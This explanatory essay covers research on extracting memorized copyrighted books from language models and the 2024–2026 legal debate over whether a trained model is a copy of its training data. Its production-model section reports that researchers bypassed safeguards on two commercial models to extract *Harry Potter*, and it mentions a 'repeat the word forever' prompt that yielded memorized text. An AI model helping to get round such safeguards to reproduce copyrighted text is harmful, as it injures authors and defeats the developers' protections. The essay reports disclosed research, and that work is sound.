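For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact text and at least a 71.6% chance of producing text within five edits of it. The method also found 1,606 *Gatsby* passages that Llama 2 70B could reproduce nearly verbatim but that had failed the exact-match test. These passages overlap, so they are not all separate stretches of the book. For 1,289 of them, the exact probability was zero, because the sampling rule allows only the 40 most likely tokens at each step and the book's wording included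 a token outside that group. The smallest Llama 2 model had only 76 such passages, so exact matching misses more as models grow.

The increase was smaller in absolute terms for Wikipedia articles. The extraction rate for OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, rose from 1.42% to 2.57%. The rate stayed near zero for articles that appeared after the model's training. In the later study of *The Da Vinci Code*, allowing near-exact matches raised the share extractable within 100,000 tries from 12.3% to 18.7%.

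### Production models

All of these measurements need a model's probabilities, which companies generally don't provide for production models, the ones they offer as a service with safeguards around them. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues therefore had to work from the output alone in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They gave each model a short piece of a book's opening and measured how much of the rest it produced. To exclude coincidences, they counted only near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book.

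They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0%, or about 3,200 words, from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They had to bypass safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but not on the other two.

Most runs on the eleven in-copyright books yielded much less, 10% or under, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced almost all of two of them, *Harry Potter* and *1984*. None of the four models got past the opening test for *The Duchess War* or for a control novel published in July 2025, after the models' training.

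The experiments show that such extraction was possible, but not how common it is. The team mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized, and for each model and book they generally reported the run that recovered the most. They also used different settings for each model, so they decline to rank the four. GPT-4.1's low score, for example, is partly due to its refusal to continue after the first chapter, and a more intensive procedure recovered more. The Claude run for *Harry Potter* cost about $120, far more than a copy of the book, while the Gemini run cost $2.44.

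Ahmed and colleagues notified the four developers on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the notice. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface. The procedure still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ended. Newer models have since replaced all four, and the percentages can't be applied to them because the training and safeguards may have changed.

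### The dispute over short matches

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported much more widespread copying by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 after additional training, in tests on 81 books by 47 authors. The models appeared to reproduce as much as 85–90% of a book. Prospective plaintiffs asked about using these results in court, and in September 2026 Cooper argued in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the measure behind them was invalid.

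The measure counts matches of only five consecutive words, pooled from 100 attempts at every excerpt. Together, those attempts produce about 100 times as much text as the book contains, so a phrase like "two cups on the table" can match by coincidence. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, so a model could sometimes rebuild a phrase from words in the prompt. The study removed matches that repeated five consecutive words of the prompt, but this filter misses phrases that arrange the prompt's words differently.

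The July 2026 experiments support the point about length. When OLMo 2 32B continued Wikipedia passages for ten tokens, it matched the original in 7.54% of cases for articles in its training data and 1.84% for articles written later, so coincidence could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. At 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

Cooper also points to one of the disputed study's controls, in which GPT-4o received its additional training on invented stories instead of real books. The model still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, although the study describes this control as showing almost no extraction. If a model can score 19.4% in a control with almost no extraction, it is hard to read the same score elsewhere as evidence that a model has memorized a fifth of a book.

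The models may still have memorized a great deal. Cooper, whose own measures compete with the study's, accepts its longest passages, of up to about 460 words, as genuine extraction, and thinks it very plausible that additional training can reveal a great deal of hidden memorization. The study doesn't report how long the individual matches were, so it is unknown how much of the 85–90% is genuine. Running the same procedure on books published after the models were trained would give a direct estimate of the false matches. Cooper may not run that test, because they announced in the same note that they were stepping back from new work in this area.

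## Whether a trained model is a copy of its training data, 2024 to 2026

Lawyers disagree about whether a model that can produce the whole of *Harry Potter* is itself a copy of the book, though hardly anyone doubts that the output is. If the model's parameters contain a copy, the company that trained it may have infringed before anyone typed a prompt, and so may everyone who downloads it. Otherwise, there is no copy until a user asks for one, and the company can blame the user.

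Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, argue that the copy is in the model. They wrote the essay in April 2024 and revised it in March 2025. Their main example is the lawsuit that the *New York Times* brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, after GPT-4 continued some of its articles nearly verbatim for hundreds of words. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had misused the system. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that the *Times* should also sue toothpick makers, because anyone who measures a toothpick precisely enough and translates the number into English in the right way can find any article in it.

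### From output to copy

The first step in Cooper and Grimmelmann's argument is that extracted text must be encoded in the model's parameters, because "there is nowhere else it could be." The toothpick is different because all the information is in the instructions for reading it, and different instructions would produce any other text just as easily. To illustrate weak evidence, Cooper and Grimmelmann asked ChatGPT to repeat the opening of *Star Trek*, then a parody they had just written. It repeated both equally well, so its output was not evidence of memorization. Extraction is stronger evidence because the output contains text that was not in the prompt, and because it works for some texts and not for others. In one 2023 experiment, researchers told ChatGPT to repeat the word "book" forever, and it eventually produced a near-exact copy of a biography of the novelist Holly Black, which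 the prompt could not have supplied.

The second step is that US law defines a copy by what people can get out of an object, so it doesn't matter that a model's parameters look like meaningless numbers, as the bytes of a PDF also do. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that player-piano rolls were not copies of the music, partly because people don't read them like sheet music. Congress brought the rolls under copyright the next year, and the current Copyright Act covers works fixed "by any method now known or later developed".

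A PDF has its own place on a disk, but one parameter in a model may contribute to thousands of things, and nobody can point to the parameters that hold a particular picture. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that the definition of a copy requires only that people can recover the work, not that it be stored separately. They also consider an objection based on the statute's section on remedies, which lists moulds, master tapes and film negatives separately from copies. A model might belong with those, as a tool for making copies. But a negative also meets the definition of a copy, and they can't imagine a court excusing someone who sold negatives of a copyrighted photograph instead of prints.

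The third step is that memorization happens during training, so any copy exists from then on, even if nobody knows about it. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare such a copy to the papyrus scrolls that Vesuvius buried in AD 79. The scrolls were copies all along, even though they were too fragile to unroll and scholars only recently managed to read them with scans and machine learning.

Because generation is partly random, a model may produce a memorized text only some of the time. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare such a model to a jukebox that plays the chosen record half the time and otherwise keeps the coin. It would be absurd to deny that the record is inside. But a monkey at a typewriter also has some minute chance of producing *A Tale of Two Cities*, so they require the probability to be high enough to rule out coincidence. Above that level, they expect courts to draw their own lines, possibly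 different ones for different purposes.

None of this makes a model illegal. They take no position on how courts should decide the pending cases, but they think fair use is a better way to excuse a model than denying that it is a copy.

### Why a model is not a video recorder

AI companies prefer to compare their models to video recorders. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable for what owners recorded on its machines, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. Microsoft relied on this comparison when it asked the court to dismiss part of the *Times* case.

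Cooper and Grimmelmann have two objections to relying on *Sony*. First, the case protects a company from indirect liability for copies that its customers make, and Sony itself had copied nothing. A company whose model is a copy has made that copy itself, which would make it a direct infringer. Second, a model can reproduce only the works it has memorized, whereas a video recorder treats *Bride of Frankenstein*, whose owner objected to taping, the same as *Mr. Rogers' Neighborhood*, whose creator was happy for people to tape it.

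The design of the surrounding system still matters, because filters and alignment affect how much memorized text reaches users. Courts have often accepted copies that stay inside a computer system as fair use. Google Books, for instance, stored complete scans but showed searchers only snippets, and it permanently withheld one page in every ten. An AI company whose model has memorized a book could make a similar defence, but Cooper and Grimmelmann suggest it might first have to take reasonable measures to keep the book out of the model's outputs.

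### Munich and London, November 2025

Until November 2025, courts paid little attention to whether a model is itself a copy of its training data, according to Lemley and Cooper's *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). Then two European courts reached opposite conclusions.

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, brought by the German music-rights society GEMA, a regional court in Munich held on 11 November that ChatGPT's model contained copies of song lyrics, which had also appeared in its outputs. The court's reasoning was similar to Cooper and Grimmelmann's. It found that the model had memorized the lyrics and that memorization made a copy under EU law. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) note in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that the court relied heavily on computer-science research. The ruling was under appeal when Lemley and Cooper wrote.

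In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photo agency's pictures. According to the judgment, the model's parameters do not directly store the pixels of the training images, and any single image affects them only slightly. Haviv and colleagues add that Getty got the model to reproduce its trademark by imitating the exact grammar and structure of real Getty captions, and that the court recognized this reliance on outside knowledge as a limitation.

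The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different models, kinds of work and evidence, under different national laws. The London court's reasoning is weaker where it generalizes from the typical image to all images. A single picture usually has little effect on the parameters, but Carlini's team extracted a portrait from Stable Diffusion, which shows that there are exceptions. Cooper and Grimmelmann would also say that a model can contain a copy of a picture without storing its pixels, as long as someone can recover the picture from it.

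### What US courts have decided

Two federal judges in California ruled in 2025 that training a language model on copyrighted books was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the court also approved scanning lawfully purchased print books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge stressed that the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books, so another plaintiff with better evidence could win.

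Both decisions were about the copies that the companies admitted making to train their models, and neither settled whether the finished model contains a copy. The *Kadrey* court did reject as "nonsensical" the broader theory that a model is a derivative work of everything used to train it. A derivative work has to be substantially similar to the original, and a model as a whole resembles no particular book. But a plaintiff could still try to prove that a model contains a copy of a specific book. The US Copyright Office takes the view that anything the parameters contain is a fixed copy, though Lemley and Cooper note that it cited no supporting case. When they wrote, in mid-2026, no US court had decided the question.

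### The 2026 prediction

Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, had worked with Cooper on the book measurements. In their joint article, they expect American courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract that work with relatively little effort.

Lemley and Cooper begin with a flaw in the copyright statute. Read literally, it treats a work as fixed in a copy only when the author has authorized that copy, so an infringing copy could never exist. Courts have ignored this problem, but they take it as a reason to look beyond the wording to the law's purpose. The definition also requires the work to be stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce it for more than a transitory period, and it is unclear how that applies to a work that appears only some of the time.

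Some older technologies are partly comparable to trained models. A video game shows every player a different sequence, but builds it from stored images, so the output copies something already in the game. The game *No Man's Sky* generates planets as the player arrives, and Lemley and Cooper think a court would say that planets nobody has visited are not yet in the game. Microsoft Word contains every letter used in *Hamlet*, but a user would have to type the play for it to appear.

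The first Harry Potter book is an easy case, because extracting it from Llama 3.1 70B works the same way every time. Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably call that a copy, or at least "near-perfect blueprints" for one. *Sandman Slim* is an easy case for the opposite conclusion. Meta trained on it, but the same procedure doesn't extract it, so they see no copy of it in the model in any meaningful legal sense, at least as far as current methods can detect.

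The hard cases are works that a model produces only after hundreds or thousands of tries. Suppose one try in 1,000 produces the text of a book. The other 999 outputs were surely not stored in the model, because it can generate more different texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. If the model generated those 999 only when prompted, it seems wrong to treat the remaining one differently. On this view, the model holds only ingredients, and "a collection of ingredients is not an end product".

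Lemley and Cooper themselves see a difficulty with a test based on how easily a model produces a memorized passage. The book's text might have a probability of one in 1,000 while each alternative has a probability of one in 100 million. A search for the most probable continuation may then return the book's text on the first attempt, so the same passage can take a thousand tries with one setting and a single try with another. This is a serious problem for the test, because the result may depend on which software the plaintiff's expert chooses.

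### What changed between the two articles

Both articles place memorized text in the model's parameters, whether or not anyone ever extracts it. They differ on what else a court needs before it calls the model a copy. The earlier essay treats it as enough that someone could reconstruct a substantial portion of the work with a probability too high for coincidence. Lemley and Cooper accept that threshold as proof of memorization, but no longer as proof that a copy persists in the model.

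The tests can give very different results for the same book. By Cooper's later measure, Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, and the 2024 argument would cover all of that text. The 2026 test might not cover even the full 12.3% that a user could extract within 100,000 tries, because that many tries takes more than a little effort.

The two articles also have different aims. Cooper and Grimmelmann explain what the statute's definition covers, while Lemley and Cooper forecast how judges will apply it and call their conclusion tentative. Oddly, their forecast implies that a better extraction method could legally turn a model into a copy without any change to its parameters, whereas the scrolls from Vesuvius were copies before anyone could read them.

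Lemley and Cooper find the result unsatisfying as policy. They would prefer a rule that depends only on whether a model generates infringing output, and they suggest that Congress could create one by deleting the word "reproduced" from the Act's definition. They are wary of asking Congress to do this, because lobbying could make the Act worse.

Lemley discloses that he represented the defendants in several AI cases, including *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, and that he had no clients as of July 2026. A rule that covered only outputs would favor those defendants. The prediction is less favorable to them, because under it a model that Meta has released to the public would probably count as containing a copy of *Harry Potter*.

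### The critics

Haviv and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers in Israel, accept that parameters contain information about the training data but deny that this makes the model a copy. Their best example is an encrypted PDF that nobody has the key to. It contains exactly as much information as the readable version, but arguably isn't a copy, because nobody can get the work out. Similarly, a hard drive arguably doesn't hold a copy of a deleted file if only an expert with special tools and prior knowledge can restore the file.

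Haviv and colleagues put extraction in the same category. A PDF reader is standard software that opens any PDF, whereas an extraction attack is unreliable and needs outside knowledge. To get passages of *The Great Gatsby*, Cooper's team had to supply other passages of *The Great Gatsby*. Haviv and colleagues also compare extraction to experiments that reconstruct pictures from brain scans. Those experiments show that the scan contains information about what a person saw, but nobody concludes that the person's brain contains a copy of the picture. They also argue that the memorization argument overlooks the role of the user, who chooses to make the copy by writing a detailed prompt.

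Lemley and Cooper reply that the brain-scan comparison leaves out the separate system, trained on other images, that turns the faint signal into a picture and fills in what is missing. Extraction uses no second system, because the model being tested writes the text itself. Cooper's control experiments with newer books support this reply by showing that the prompts aren't supplying the answers. The complaint about outside knowledge is also weak for *Harry Potter*, where the prompt was a fragment of the first sentence.

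This answers the doubt about evidence but not the encrypted PDF example, where the information is present and the question is whether presence is enough. On that question, Lemley and Cooper have moved much closer to their critics, since they too now make the legal answer depend on how easily people can retrieve the work. The two sides still disagree about current law. Haviv and colleagues think it already separates memorization from copying. Lemley and Cooper like that distinction as policy but doubt that US law supports it, because courts have generally refused to require that a copy communicate anything to anyone.

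Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, focuses on fair use. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, asks the federal court in New York to consider the issue in the combined copyright cases against OpenAI, which include the *Times* suit. The proposed brief, dated 29 October 2026, supports neither side. Sag argues that technical copying is fair use if it never communicates an author's expression to a new audience, unless it significantly harms the market. In one heading, he writes that courts should measure whether a use is transformative "by outputs under realistic conditions". By that standard, a passage that a model produces only on a researcher's thousandth attempt should count for very little.

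Cooper has partly answered this. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that no stable line separates "adversarial" users from typical ones, and that companies can foresee some adversarial use and guard against it. In the later tests on four production models, the testers didn't have to bypass the safeguards on two of them, but they were still trying to extract a book. Lemley and Cooper acknowledge that researchers have rarely studied how often models regurgitate text to users who aren't looking for it, and that is the figure most needed to apply Sag's standard. Cooper and Grimmelmann also agree that it "almost certainly" matters to fair use whether common prompts produce memorized text 5% or 50% of the time. So Sag's argument is compatible with calling the model a copy, and it may well be the stronger defence for AI companies.

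### What follows if a model is a copy

A model that contains a copy is presumptively infringing even if it never outputs the copied text. A few memorized passages may be enough, provided they include more than a trivial amount of protected expression, which a standard copyright notice does not.

US courts can order infringing copies destroyed, and the *Times* has asked for the destruction of all GPT and other language models that incorporate its work. Lemley and Cooper think a court would have good reasons to refuse. Removing only the memorized articles would be a milder remedy, but it would be subject to the limits of unlearning that Cooper had already described.

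A defendant could argue that a copy nobody can practically retrieve is too trivial to count. Courts have excused films that show artworks briefly and out of focus in the background, even when the whole work is visible. Lemley and Cooper admit that applying this reasoning to a model would extend the doctrine. Fair use may be a stronger defense. If a memorized text only helps the model write new and different things, the reasoning that excused training could also excuse the model. The main difference is that the model is usually a commercial product, and the Supreme Court gave commercial purpose more weight in a 2023 case about Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince.

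Developers of open-weight models are worse off on most of these points. Each download makes another copy of whatever the model contains, which could increase the damages. It is also harder to argue that a copy is practically irretrievable when anyone can run the model without filters and prompt it as often as they like. Lemley and Cooper think it makes little sense to penalize open models for how developers distribute them, but they see that penalty as the result of applying the law strictly.

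Their test would also make class actions harder for plaintiffs. A class action works best when one piece of evidence settles the main question for everybody, such as whether a company downloaded a pirated library. But whether a model contains a copy depends on the model and the book. J. K. Rowling could probably prove that Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of her first novel, but that would not help Richard Kadrey, and it might not even help her against an earlier Llama model. A court would have to examine the books one by one or find some way to group them. Testing also takes a lot of computation. Cooper's team used more than a year of processor time on its 200 books, a tiny part of Llama's training data. A company that wanted to license only the works its model has memorized therefore couldn't feasibly identify them.

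The New York court has let the OpenAI cases proceed without having to resolve any of this. In 2025 it refused to dismiss claims that some outputs were substantially similar to the plaintiffs' works, and those claims don't depend on whether the model itself is a copy.
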